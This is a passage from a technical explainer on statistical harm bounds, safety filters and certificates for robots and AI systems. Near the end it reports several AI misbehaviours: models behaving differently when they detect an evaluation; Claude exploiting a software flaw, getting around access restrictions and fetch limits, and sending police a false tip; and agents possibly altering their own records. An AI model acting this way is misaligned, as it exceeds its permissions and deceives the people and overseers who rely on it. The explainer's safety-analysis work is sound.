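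The exact constraint uses only the part with $\min(g,0)$, which ignores how severe a violation is. The CVaR version adds the part with $\max(g,0)$. Moving this part to the other side of the inequality gives the exact constraint, but a convex function on that side makes the problem non-convex. The algorithm therefore replaces that function with its tangent at the current action, solves the resulting convex problem, and repeats from the new action. A tangent never lies above a convex function, so every action along the way satisfies the exact constraint, and the objective value never rises.

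In the parcel-box problem, the CVaR version requires $x - 0.24 \le 0$. The part it adds is $0.2(x-0.2)$ for overhangs between 0.2 and 0.5 m, because ten of the closest 50 runs are in harm. Starting from 0.24 m, the next step solves

$$x - 0.24 \le 0.2(x-0.2),$$

which gives $x \le 0.25$. One step thus recovers the exact answer, because here the added part is a straight line.

The method can stop at an action that no small change improves, even if a better one exists elsewhere. It also needs a starting action that already satisfies the exact constraint. Wang and colleagues prove that, with a suitable start, the first step does at least as well as the CVaR version, and their method can find an action when the CVaR version has none. The new method does better than ALSO-X#, an earlier method that searches over objective values, on some problems and worse on others. Starting the new method from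 ALSO-X#'s answer gives a result at least as good as that answer.

They tested the method by looking for the cheapest portfolio that would reach a target return. With 50 assets and 100 observations, the method matched the exact program's cost in all six settings. It took at most 0.05 seconds on average, while the exact program took between 0.6 and 8 seconds. In a harder version with five targets and 1,000 observations, the exact program never finished within an hour. The method took 3 to 6 seconds and matched or beat the best solution the exact program had found. Its portfolios cost up to 40% less than those from the CVaR version.

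Those savings may come from allowing violations in the worst cases, which matters to a safety engineer. In both tests, 8% of the observations were deliberately bad, with returns reduced to between 2% and 20% of normal. The limits were 10% or 20%, so a method that ignores severity can allow violations in all the bad observations and plan for the rest. In data about people, those could be the runs that most need attention, so the engineer should check which runs the solver allowed to violate the constraint before accepting its action.

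### A filter that decides when to stop

A moving robot doesn't have time to solve a large optimization problem before it acts. *Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties* (Cherenson, Lee and colleagues, 2026) therefore reduces the choice of action to a single number. The robot has a main controller built for performance and a backup controller built for safety, and the number, set by a safety filter, is how much longer the main controller may drive before the backup takes over.

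At each decision, the filter evaluates $M$ possible switching times. For each one, it simulates $N$ runs with random disturbances and records each run's safety margin $H$. The margin is negative if the vehicle enters the unsafe region or ends outside a set of states where the backup can keep it safe.

The simulator's disturbances may be wrong, so the filter allows for every distribution in a type-infinity Wasserstein ball of radius $\beta$ around them. If changing the disturbances by a distance $d$ changes the margin by at most $L\,d$, the key lemma is

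$$\sup_{W_\infty(Q,P)\le\beta} Q(H<0) \le P(H\le L\beta).$$

The proof uses the fact that any $Q$ in the ball comes from moving each simulated disturbance by at most $\beta$. If a moved disturbance causes a failure, the margin before the move was at most $L\beta$. The filter therefore only has to count the simulated runs that fail or come within $L\beta$ of failure, without searching for a worst-case distribution.

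An exact binomial bound then turns the count into an upper limit on $P(H\le L\beta)$. The filter accepts a switching time if that limit is at most $(\varepsilon-\alpha)/(1-\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the probability that the backup later fails to keep the vehicle safe. With $\varepsilon = 10\%$ and $\alpha = 5\%$, this threshold is 5.3%. Because the filter tests $M$ switching times at once, each binomial bound must hold with higher confidence. The filter chooses the latest switching time it accepts, or keeps the previous plan if it accepts none.

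The same calculation gave the delivery robot's 95% limit of about 1.7% on the probability of contact after a shift. It used real test runs instead of simulations, with the clearance as the margin and $L = 1$, and ten of the 1,000 runs came within the shift allowance of contact. For the robot, the binomial bound covers sampling error in real tests and the allowance covers later changes. In the filter, the binomial bound covers only the error from running a limited number of simulations, so $\beta$ has to cover every difference between the simulator and reality.

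Because a type-infinity ball leaves out rare failures to detect an obstacle, the simulator itself has to include them.

#### Three simulated vehicles

The first tests used a simplified car that can't stop and has to steer around two obstacles. Cherenson and colleagues checked single decisions against 10,000 long simulations for each switching time. The filter's choice met its limit in 94% to 100% of trials, depending on the settings, and the theorem guaranteed at least 90%. They generated the simulator's disturbances by shifting the true ones by no more than $\beta$, so the ball contained the true distribution by design. The experiment tested the theorem, but not whether an engineer could know $\beta$ in practice.

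The filter kept the car safe in 24 of 25 complete trips from random starts. The best of four rival methods, which used a linear approximation of the car, kept it safe in seven. For two of the four rivals, failing to find a solution counted as unsafe. An earlier version of the filter, which doesn't allow for random disturbances of this kind, kept the car safe in four trips. The new filter took about 20 milliseconds per decision and reached the goal in 7.5 seconds on average, a second later than the earlier version.

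The other tests ran a racing car and an F-16 fighter with and without the filter, over 50 trials each. The car drove half a lap of the Barcelona circuit, and the F-16 flew low through a narrow canyon.

| Test | Safe without the filter | Safe with the filter | Time under backup control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing car, normally distributed noise | 92% | 94% | 1.0% |
| Racing car, noise based on driving records | 76% | 92% | 2.3% |
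| F-16 | 40% | 88% | 13.9% |

The difference in the first row is a single trial, but the other two are large. In those two rows, speed fell only slightly, from 52.5 to 51.6 m/s for the racing car with realistic noise and from 200 to 194 m/s for the F-16.

These results support the filter as an engineering method, but the theorem doesn't cover them. Cherenson and colleagues designed the backup controllers for the racing car and the F-16 by hand and didn't prove that these controllers could keep the vehicles safe. They also used fixed values of $L$, 2 for the car and 50 for the F-16, without proving that the margin never changes faster than these values allow. If the true $L$ is larger somewhere, the filter counts too few runs as near failures, and its bound may be too low.

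### Many decisions in a row

The guarantee applies to each decision separately. When the filter accepts a plan, the probability of failure is at most $\varepsilon$ for as long as the vehicle follows that plan. But the filter may soon replace it with one that lets the main controller drive a little longer, and the new plan has its own failure probability of up to $\varepsilon$. Cherenson and colleagues note that repeated use compounds the uncertainty.

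Their tests suggest how much this can matter. When they set $\varepsilon$ to 50% for the simplified car, only three of 25 trips ended safely. If the limit had applied to whole trips, the probability of three or fewer safe trips would have been below 1 in 10,000. At 10%, 20 of the 25 trips were safe, which is below the 90% that a whole-trip limit would require, but the shortfall could be due to chance.

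A union bound gives a guarantee for the whole trip by adding up the risks of all the plans. To keep the total within 1% over 100 plans, the operator can limit each one to 0.01%. If the filter runs indefinitely, the limits have to shrink from one plan to the next. They could start at 0.5% and halve each time, which keeps the sum from exceeding 1% but reduces the limit to about 0.001% by the tenth plan.

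Such limits soon require more simulation than is practical. Certifying one plan at 1% with 95% confidence takes 299 simulated runs with no near failure. Certifying 100 plans at 0.01% each, with 95% confidence in all of them together, takes about 76,000 such runs per plan, even if the filter considers only one switching time.

The same arithmetic explains why the simplified car spent all its time under backup control and never reached its goal when $\varepsilon$ was 1%. The threshold for accepting a plan at that setting was 0.50%, but with 50 switching times, 1,000 simulations per switching time and 99% confidence, the binomial bound is 0.85% even if no simulated run comes near failure. The filter therefore could never have accepted a plan, however safe the road. About 1,700 simulations per switching time would have made acceptance possible.

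Adding up risks is cautious, but it stays valid when failures are related. For example, a simulator that overestimates tyre grip does so at every decision, so failures tend to cluster. Multiplying the chances of success, as in $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, assumes that each decision's probability of failure is still at most $\varepsilon$ given that the earlier ones succeeded, which separate guarantees for each decision don't establish. The expected number of failures also adds up without assuming independence. If the robot's 1.7% bound holds for every run, the expected number of contacts in 10,000 runs is at most 170, even if contacts cluster in icy weather.

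Confidence levels need adjusting for repeated calculations over time, just as they do for several controllers. If an operator recalculates the largest safe overhang every month from new runs, each month's set needs 99.6% coverage to give 95% coverage for the year. The higher coverage requires a larger radius, which usually means a smaller box.

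## Applying the bounds to AI systems and checking them

Some harm bounds can be calculated without knowing how a system works. If a neural network steers the delivery robot, 1,000 independent runs without contact still bound its contact rate at 0.30% with 95% confidence, because the binomial calculation uses only the number of runs and contacts. Other bounds depend on how the system would respond to inputs that nobody tested. Calculating a bound over a Wasserstein ball around test images requires finding the largest loss near each image, and a network can respond very differently to two images that look alike. For language models, the analyst also has to decide what makes two texts "near" each other.

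### Certificates for neural networks

In *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2018), Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi found a case where gradient search gives the exact inner maximum. They fixed the penalty $\lambda$ in the Wasserstein dual instead of the radius, and subtracted $\lambda d^2$ from the loss, where $d$ is the distance between the original input and the altered one. A network's loss usually has many local peaks, so a search starting from the original input may stop at a low one. But if $\lambda$ is large enough, the penalty curves more sharply than the loss can, so the loss minus the penalty has a single peak. With one input variable and a loss whose second derivative never exceeds 6, any $\lambda$ above 3 is enough, because the second derivative of $\lambda d^2$ is $2\lambda$. For a type-2 ball of radius $\theta$, the average peak value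 over the sample plus $\lambda\theta^2$ then bounds the worst-case expected loss, apart from an allowance for sampling error.

This works best for small shifts, because a large $\lambda$ makes the bound rise quickly with the radius. It also needs a proven limit on the curvature of the loss. Networks built from ReLU units, which leave positive inputs unchanged and set negative ones to zero, generally have no such limit because their slope can change abruptly.

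Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift*, use the Lipschitz bound instead. They assume that the inputs shift by a type-1 distance of at most $\rho$, while the probabilities of the correct answers to any given input stay the same. If the loss changes by at most $L_\ell$ times the change in the prediction, and the prediction $f(X)$ by at most $L_f$ times the change in the input, their theorem states that

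$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(f(X),Y)] \le \mathbb{E}_P[\ell(f(X),Y)] + \rho L_\ell L_f.$$

The theorem is false as stated, because its proof ignores that different inputs can have different correct answers. A network that outputs "no person" for every image has an $L_f$ of zero, so the formula allows no increase in its error rate under any shift. But if 1% of the test images show a person and 50% of the images from a busier street do, its error rate rises from 1% to 50%. The inequality holds if every moved input keeps its original label, as in the paper's worked example. Otherwise the analyst must add a limit on how quickly the correct answer changes with the input, which can't be determined from the network's weights.

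Even with this repair, $L_f$ must be a proven upper limit. Multiplying the maximum factors by which each layer can stretch distances gives such a limit, but it is often too large to be useful. If three layers each stretch distances up to fivefold, this limit is 125. With a radius of 0.01 and $L_\ell = 1$, the shift term is then 1.25, which is useless for a loss that never exceeds 1.

Verification software can get tighter limits by replacing each ReLU unit with a few inequalities. If a unit's input $s$ lies between −1 and 3, its output $t$ satisfies $t \ge 0$, $t \ge s$ and $t \le 0.75(s+1)$. The largest network output these inequalities allow may be above the true maximum but is never below it. Others can check this bound using a dual certificate. For a network with 50 inputs, 200 hidden units and 10 outputs, Gokavarapu and colleagues estimate that four passes of such a method take about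 48,000 multiplications and additions. An exact method may have to consider each uncertain unit as both on and off, which could mean about a trillion cases for 40 such units.

Sampling can't replace these proofs, because the steepest slope between sampled inputs is only a lower limit on the Lipschitz constant, and using it can make the harm bound too low. One lemma in the same paper has a similar fault, because it infers a slope limit from the range of the network's output. A ReLU network's output can zigzag between 0 and 0.1 with slopes as steep as we like.

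A failed attack doesn't prove that no input causes a violation, as Gokavarapu and colleagues show with a simple construction. If one in a million possible inputs causes a violation, 10,000 random attempts have a 99% chance of missing all of them.

### Are larger models more robust?

Language models can learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, study how well this works when the task comes from a different distribution than expected. Their theorem covers a one-layer network with linear attention, a simplified version of the mechanism in language models. Each task is a linear regression with $d$ unknown weights, which follow a normal distribution, and the true distribution lies within a type-2 Wasserstein ball of radius $\rho$. With $N$ examples in the prompt, the worst-case expected loss is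 at most the nominal one plus

$$C_1\rho\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}} + C_2\frac{\rho^2}{\sqrt N}$$

and a term of order $1/N$. Here $m$ is the width of each attention head, which serves as the measure of model size. They conclude that the largest tolerable radius grows like $\sqrt m$.

The factor $\sqrt{d/m}$ in the proof comes from an assumption about how steeply the loss can vary. Another result in the paper shows that the fully trained network makes the same predictions as ridge regression, a standard statistical method. The formula for those predictions doesn't contain the network's width, $m$, so two fully trained networks of different widths would have the same worst-case loss. The proof assistant Lean checked the key derivations, but that doesn't show that the assumption fits the model.

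In experiments on synthetic tasks with widths from 4 to 1,024, the tolerable radius grew roughly as $m^{0.453}$, close to the predicted exponent of 0.5. Zhang and his co-authors also gave 21 language models with between 0.1 and 7 billion parameters examples with some labels reversed, and measured the largest share of reversed labels at which accuracy stayed above 70%. For three Qwen2.5 models with eight examples, that share rose from 0.44 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.51 at 1.5 billion and 0.59 at 3 billion.

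These figures don't test the theorem, since reversing labels doesn't correspond to a Wasserstein ball, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. A model that still answers correctly when most of its examples are wrong is probably relying on earlier training rather than the examples. Across all 21 models, tolerance also correlated at 0.90 with accuracy on unaltered examples, so the trend may largely reflect how good each model was at the task. A model's larger size alone is therefore not a good reason for a developer to reduce the shift allowance.

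### Bounds on harmful text

For a language model, an analyst can define harm as an output that a classifier or human reviewer labels harmful. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) bounds the probability of such an output for one fixed prompt. The model chooses each word or word fragment at random, so repeated answers are independent samples and the exact binomial method applies. If all 1,000 sampled answers are harmless, the upper end of the paper's two-sided 99% interval for this probability is 0.53%.

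Searching for harmful answers also gives a lower bound on the probability of harm, which is certain apart from errors by the classifier. The model supplies the probability of each part of an answer, and the product of these is the probability of the whole answer. If a search finds two different harmful answers with probabilities of 1 and 3 in a million, the total probability of harm is at least 4 in a million. Random sampling would need about 250,000 answers, on average, to find one of them. The search follows patterns in the network's internal activity that distinguish harmful from harmless responses. If those patterns are misleading, the lower bound is smaller but still valid.

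A lower bound on harm can show that a model is too dangerous to release, but not that it is safe enough to release. The upper bound applies only to the tested prompt and settings. In one example, the classifier found no harmful answers at a lower temperature (which controls how random the output is) but four at a higher temperature.

*BEAVER* (2025) extends lower bounds to a distribution of prompts. From a sample of adversarial contexts designed to extract private information, it concludes with 95% confidence that, for each of five models, at least 42% of such contexts are risky. If these contexts made up 1% of real use, at least 0.42% of all conversations would be risky. The bound does not cover a different mix of attacks.

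Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, do bound an expected loss under shift. An analyst has labelled texts from the old distribution and unlabelled texts from the new one. Reweighting the old texts to resemble the new ones gives an estimate of the new loss, but it misses differences that the numerical representation of the text doesn't capture, such as who wrote it. The bound adds

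$$c\,C_Y C_D\,\sigma\nu$$

to the estimate. The analyst can estimate $\sigma$, the typical error in predicting the loss from the representation, and $\nu$, the root-mean-square size of the weights. The other three numbers describe the missing variables: how well they predict the loss ($C_Y$), how much they change the weights ($C_D$), and how closely the two effects are related ($c$). The data don't determine these three, so Lin and her co-authors choose plausible values by comparison with variables they can observe.

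Although their experiments concern prediction losses, the formula also works for a 0–1 harm loss. Suppose the estimated harm rate is 0.1% and the text representation barely predicts which outputs will be harmful, so that $\sigma$ is about 0.032. With $\nu = 2$, $C_Y = 0.3$, $C_D = 0.5$ and $c = 1$, the bound is 1.05%. Raising $C_Y$ and $C_D$ to 1 increases it to 6.4%. Sampling error would add to both figures.

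The method also requires that every text that can occur in use had some chance of appearing in the old data. An attack that nobody had invented when the developer collected the data breaks this condition. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) instead uses a second model to generate harmful prompts, and its theorem assumes that their distribution is close to that of real harmful prompts in total variation. If a loss lies between −1 and 1 and the distance is 5%, the two expected losses differ by at most 0.1. The developer still has to show that the distance is at most 5%.

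### When are two texts close?

The number of changed words is a poor ground distance for a harm bound. Deleting one word, "not", from "do not cross if someone is near" reverses the instruction, while translating the sentence into French changes every word but keeps the meaning.

Developers often use embeddings instead, which turn each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings are close together. But Lin and colleagues point out that embeddings almost inevitably lose information. Suppose 3% of the harmless test conversations have the same embedding as some harmful text. Each is then at zero distance from a harmful text, so the upper probability of harm is at least 3% at any positive radius. If the embedding places dangerous variations far from the test conversations, the bound may be much too low.

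For an agent, which acts by using software tools, a better distance might be the number of safeguards that would have to fail before an action caused harm. Suppose that in 20 of 1,000 independent tasks, a single check stopped the agent from deleting a customer's files, while the other tasks were at least three checks from harm. A radius of 0.01 checks per task allows 10 checks to fail across the 1,000 tasks. That could turn 10 of the 20 near misses into harms, so the upper probability is 1.0%. This distance treats all checks as equally hard to get past, but a password prompt should count for more than a warning message if it fails far less often.

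### Test cases that fail together

A developer might write 50 scenarios and have a language model rephrase each one 20 times. If the 1,000 resulting tests produce no harmful outputs, the binomial limit is 0.30% only if the tests are independent. All 20 versions of a scenario may succeed or fail together. In that case there are only 50 independent observations and the limit is 5.8%, as with the robot's 50 days. Writing more scenarios would lower that limit, but rephrasing each one 200 times wouldn't.

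The scenarios must also be independent draws from the relevant distribution. If one team wrote them all, or one language model generated them all, they may omit the same kinds of cases. This is a particular concern if the language model is closely related to the model under test.

Reusing tests causes another kind of dependence. Suppose a developer finds three failures, trains the model to avoid them, and then finds no failures when rerunning the same tests. That result partly reflects the extra training, so the binomial limit requires new tests.

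### Users and agents that respond

A safeguard can change the distribution it was meant to handle. People who learn that the robot always stops may step in front of it more often, and users who meet a filter may reword their requests. For each safeguard $x$, the analyst therefore needs a set $\mathcal{P}(x)$ that includes the distributions people's responses could produce, not one fixed set for all safeguards.

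Suppose an attack on a language model succeeds in 1 of every 1,000 independent attempts. Someone who tries 100 times has about a 10% chance of at least one success. Once they find a prompt that works, they can reuse and share it. If half of later attempts succeed, the KL divergence of the new distribution from the original is 2.8 nats, far above the radii of 0.01 and 0.1 used for the robot. The developer should therefore measure the success rate again with testers who know about the safeguard and can adapt to it.

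The AI system itself may respond to being tested. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six OpenAI models in safety evaluations and in comparable real use. The tasks involved warnings, restrictions or obstacles that called for a safe decision. All six models succeeded less often in the evaluations. Telling a model only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured substantially shifted its success rate. Giving it a false objective shifted the rate in the opposite direction.

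For these models, a bound from the evaluations might be cautious, but the gap could go the other way for another model. Measuring the gap directly, as Hsu and Arnesen do, gives the analyst some evidence for a shift allowance.

The forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports related figures from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, evidence from inside the model linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that the system card gives little indication of how the model's behaviour changed. Without that information, someone using the audit to bound harm in the same situations outside a test would have to allow for any outcome in 43% of them, so the upper probability of harm would be at least 43%.

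### Harms missing from the outcome space

Increasing the radius of an ambiguity set can't account for a harm that the analyst's outcomes don't describe. If a test records only whether an agent finished its task and whether its text was offensive, we can't determine from any distribution over those records how often the agent sent a false report to the police.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes unintended actions Claude took on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, and worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or fee. It also used link-shortening services to get around limits on its tool for fetching web pages. *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), by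 the news agency IANS, reports a case in which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a tip about a homicide, claiming to recall someone who matched a description. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact.

One remedy is to list the allowed actions and count any other action as a violation. After 1,000 independent tasks with no violations, the 95% upper confidence limit on the violation rate is 0.30%. This limit covers unlisted actions that nobody foresaw, provided the log would have recorded them. However, the method counts many harmless actions as violations, and it can miss harm from an allowed action, such as entering false information on an approved website.

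Anthropic also restricted some kinds of internet access during testing, according to IANS. Removing the means to cause a harm can be easier to justify than an estimate of how often the harm would occur.

### The most alarming plausible hypothesis

An analyst can keep several hypotheses about the world, rather than a ball around one model, and use the highest probability of harm that any plausible hypothesis predicts. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) prove conditions under which this is a valid bound. They start with a finite or countable list of hypotheses, each with a prior weight, and update the weights as data arrive. They rank the hypotheses by posterior weight and keep each one whose weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it.

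Suppose the true hypothesis is on the list with prior weight $w$, and $\alpha < \delta w$. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the highest harm probability among the hypotheses remaining in the set is at least the true harm probability. The proof uses the fact that data tend to raise the weight of the hypothesis that produced them. The chance that the true hypothesis's weight ever falls below $\delta w$ is at most $\delta$. Since the weights sum to 1, a hypothesis with weight above $\alpha$ always stays in the set.

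Suppose the robot's possible contact rates are 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 3%, each with a prior weight of 20%. After 1,000 clean runs, the first three have posterior weights of about 68%, 28% and 4%, and the other two have almost none. For 95% confidence, $\alpha$ must be below 1%. The first three hypotheses then remain, so the bound is 0.3%.

| Calculation | Probability of contact |
|---|---|
| Average over the posterior | 0.05% |
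| KL ball of radius 0.01 around the posterior | 0.06% |
| Most alarming plausible hypothesis | 0.3% |
| KL ball of radius 0.01 around the average prediction | 0.60% |

The ball around the posterior again gives a low figure, because putting all the weight on the 0.3% hypothesis would take 3.3 nats.

Bengio and colleagues use a list of hypotheses instead of a radius, but it has a similar effect. A true rate of 0.2% isn't on the list of five, so the theorem wouldn't apply to it. With 1,000 equally weighted rates from 0.01% to 10%, the gaps between rates are much smaller, but each rate's prior weight is only 0.1%. A lower $\alpha$ then keeps more hypotheses, and the bound rises to 0.76%.

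The theorem also allows dependent data, if the hypotheses describe the dependence correctly. Its guarantee holds at all times simultaneously, so an operator could update the robot's bound after each run without the stricter confidence level that monthly recalculations of the parcel-box limit needed.

Bengio and colleagues tested the rule in a simulated game with ten possible actions and 1,024 hypotheses about their rewards. An unusually high reward made the game "explode", and a guardrail blocked any action whose estimated probability of explosion was too high. Over 10,000 games, a very small $\alpha$ prevented most explosions but blocked almost every action. With a large $\alpha$, explosions were frequent, and the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a 50% chance of causing one. The theorem requires $\alpha$ to be below about 1 in 20,000 for 95% confidence, which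 would make the guardrail very cautious.

In realistic problems, nobody can list every hypothesis or compute the exact posterior. A search for the most alarming hypothesis can also miss it, which makes the bound too low. An incomplete search for an adversarial image causes the same error.

Training several neural networks is a practical way to get a range of predictions. Wang, Faza and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, train each network on a different share of the examples, from the hardest half to all of them. The lowest and highest probabilities that the networks give to each class define a credal set. If five networks put the probability of a person ahead at 1%, 2%, 2%, 4% and 9%, the upper probability is 9%. The method recognized unfamiliar inputs better than earlier credal methods did. But all the networks learn from the same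 data and can share a mistake, so their range isn't a confidence interval.

### An honest predictor

A neural network that estimates the probability of harm might give misleading answers. A follow-up paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), proposes training a predictor to approximate a Bayesian posterior without rewarding it for the effects of its predictions. The training data distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that the predictor learns to explain claims instead of imitating them. A guardrail then blocks any action whose estimated probability of harm is too high.

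The theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. It groups all possible predictors by training loss, and $R$ is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group before training. If training raises any group's share at most $C$-fold, the probability of a dangerous result is at most $C \times R$. For example, if at most one predictor in a million is dangerous in any group and training raises any group's share at most a thousandfold, the probability is at most 0.1%.

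Bengio and colleagues argue that $R$ is small because causing a serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and that $C$ is small because training doesn't reward those errors. The argument doesn't cover harm from a single honest mistake, misuse by people, or hazards that the posterior misses. It also concerns the probability of a training outcome, so it can't replace a bound on harm per run. The guardrail uses the posterior's average prediction, which in the robot example is 0.05%, compared with 0.3% under the most alarming plausible hypothesis.

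Predictions can also change the events they describe. Suppose operators slow the robot down whenever its predicted risk is above 2%, which cuts the true risk from 5% to 1%. A published prediction of 5% is then too high because the robot slows down, and one of 1% is too low because it doesn't. Bengio and his co-authors have the predictor estimate what would follow from publishing each answer, and leave the choice of answer to separate software with explicit rules. A certificate for the robot should state whether it bounds the risk at the slower speed or at the normal speed.

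### A certificate for the delivery robot

The certificate below shows the earlier calculation that combined a 0.15 m reduction in clearance with a small share of runs in which anything may happen.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Harm | Any contact with a person during one run |
| System | The tested controller at its normal speed, with a bumper up to 0.10 m wider |
| Data | 1,000 test runs, none with a recorded clearance of 0.15 m or less |
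| Ambiguity set | Clearances fall by at most $r$ from the test-site distribution, except in a share $\varepsilon$ of runs where anything may happen |
| Radius $r$ | 0.15 m: 0.10 m for the bumper and 0.05 m for the largest sensor error |
| Share $\varepsilon$ | 0.7%: 0.5% for untested conditions, which the dispatch software enforces, and 0.2% for faults that leave no trace in the log |
| Confidence | 95%, over the random draw of the test runs |
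| Bound | 1.0% per run |
| Unproved assumptions | The test runs were independent; people walk no closer than in the tests, except in the share $\varepsilon$; 0.2% is enough for hidden faults; the log records every contact |

The bound is $0.993 \times 0.30\% + 0.7\%$, or 1.0%. It holds only if the engineers chose $r$ before the tests. They should also report the bound for a larger radius, because at 0.20 m the ten closest runs count as possible contacts and the bound rises to 2.4%.

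A limit of 1.0% per run still allows up to 100 expected contacts in 10,000 runs, which few towns would accept. The operator can also use the certificate to decide when to withdraw the robot, because if the bound is correct and runs are independent, the probability of four or more contacts in the first 100 runs is less than 2%.

### Faults a reviewer should test for

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) states that a safety claim is "only as sound as the eval behind it". A reviewer can look for specific faults by rerunning parts of the analysis.

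The most thorough check is to repeat the whole procedure on simulated robots whose contact rates are known. Some of these rates should be just above the bound the procedure would give, because that is where it is most likely to be wrong. For a robot with a contact rate of 0.31%, a 95% binomial limit should be too low in about 45 of 1,000 simulated test programmes. The same check would show that the robot's bound of 0.135%, which came from the large-sample radius, is unreliable.

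Setting an implausibly large radius shows whether the set can include the harm at all. A KL ball around the robot's test data, which contain no contact, still gives contact a probability of zero. Another quick check is to change the units. If the bound changes when tilt is measured in radians instead of degrees, the analyst has not converted the ground distance properly.

If a bound depends on a neural network, the reviewer should ask for a proof of the inner maximum or the Lipschitz constant. If the developer has only a search and no proof, the reviewer can plant a known harmful input near a test case and see whether the search finds it. The search is unreliable if it misses the planted input, but it may still miss other harmful inputs even if it finds that one.

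The raw records may show dependence between runs and selection among versions. The reviewer can group runs by day, street or prompt template and recalculate the bound with each group as one observation. The reviewer should also ask how many versions the developer tested. If the robot's controller was the best of 20 versions, the binomial limit rises from 0.30% to 0.60% and the certificate's bound rises from 1.0% to 1.3%.

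Staging contacts with a dummy shows how many the log misses. If the sensors record only half of them, a limit of 0.30% on recorded contacts means a limit of 0.60% on real ones. The problem is worse for an agent that can alter its own records. Bengio and colleagues point out that "harm occurred" and "harm was recorded" predict the same data until the recording first fails, so past data fit both equally well. They suggest counting interference with the records as a harm, so that a guardrail can try to prevent the first instance.

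Finally, the reviewer should compare the tested version with the one in use. After a software update, the 1,000 clean runs are evidence about the old controller. Unless the engineers can prove a limit on how differently the new controller behaves, the count of clean runs restarts at zero.
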